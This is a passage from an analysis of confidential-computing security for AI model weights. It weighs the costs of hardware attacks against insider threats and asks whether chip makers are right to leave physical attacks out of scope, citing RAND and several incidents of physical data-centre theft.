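Being caught accounts for two-thirds of the cost in this case. If the developer sent the key through a vulnerable CPU, F might fall from $20 million to $1 million, but the total would fall only from $75 million to $56 million. Guards, searches and supervision therefore add more to the cost of an attack than a more resistant chip does, provided they make discovery likely. For the camera, F is almost the entire cost and no guard is present, so the chip's resistance matters most.

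An insider would probably still be the better choice for this attacker. If recruiting someone who can copy the weights costs $40 million in total and works 15% of the time, the average profit is $110 million. The hardware attack becomes attractive mainly after the developer restricts who can copy the weights.

### The dispute over excluding physical attacks

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA place physical attacks wholly or partly outside their threat models. The main argument for this is that TEEs are usually in buildings with guards, cameras and locked racks. An intruder has to enter in person, risks arrest, and can usually tamper with only a few machines, whereas a software flaw can expose thousands of servers to someone in another country. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* takes the same position and describes confidential computing as aimed mainly at malicious software.

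Full physical protection would also burden every customer, including those unlikely to face a physical attack. Checking memory for old data requires extra reads and space, and a tamper-responding enclosure makes repairs harder. A hospital that mainly fears a hacked hypervisor may reasonably prefer a faster and cheaper server, since a TEE that fails against an interposer is still much better for it than no TEE.

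Guards are a weaker defense when the customer distrusts the cloud provider, because the guards work for the provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list customers' own premises and small sites close to users as places where a developer could run a confidential model. There, the person who wants to copy the model may own the server, hold the keys to the room and have as much time as they like.

A government can also override the guards. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations operating there. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

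Ordinary criminals also break into data facilities. In one of RAND's examples, thieves overpowered a guard at a facility in Chicago and stole servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. RAND also reports that almost 12% of more than 20,000 data breaches disclosed in the United States had some physical element. Physical access is therefore a normal part of data theft, but the figure doesn't measure how often anyone attacks a TEE, since it may include incidents as simple as a stolen laptop.

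The exclusion is easiest to justify for data in the memory of a well-guarded server, because an attacker has to reach that particular machine and the owner can ask the provider how it controls access. It is hardest to justify for attestation keys, because an attacker can extract them from a purchased chip. A manufacturer could leave memory on the victim's server out of scope but promise that a key taken from one chip will not be accepted for another owner's machine. AMD's and Intel's owner endorsements already provide part of this protection, but only if customers use them and key servers require them.
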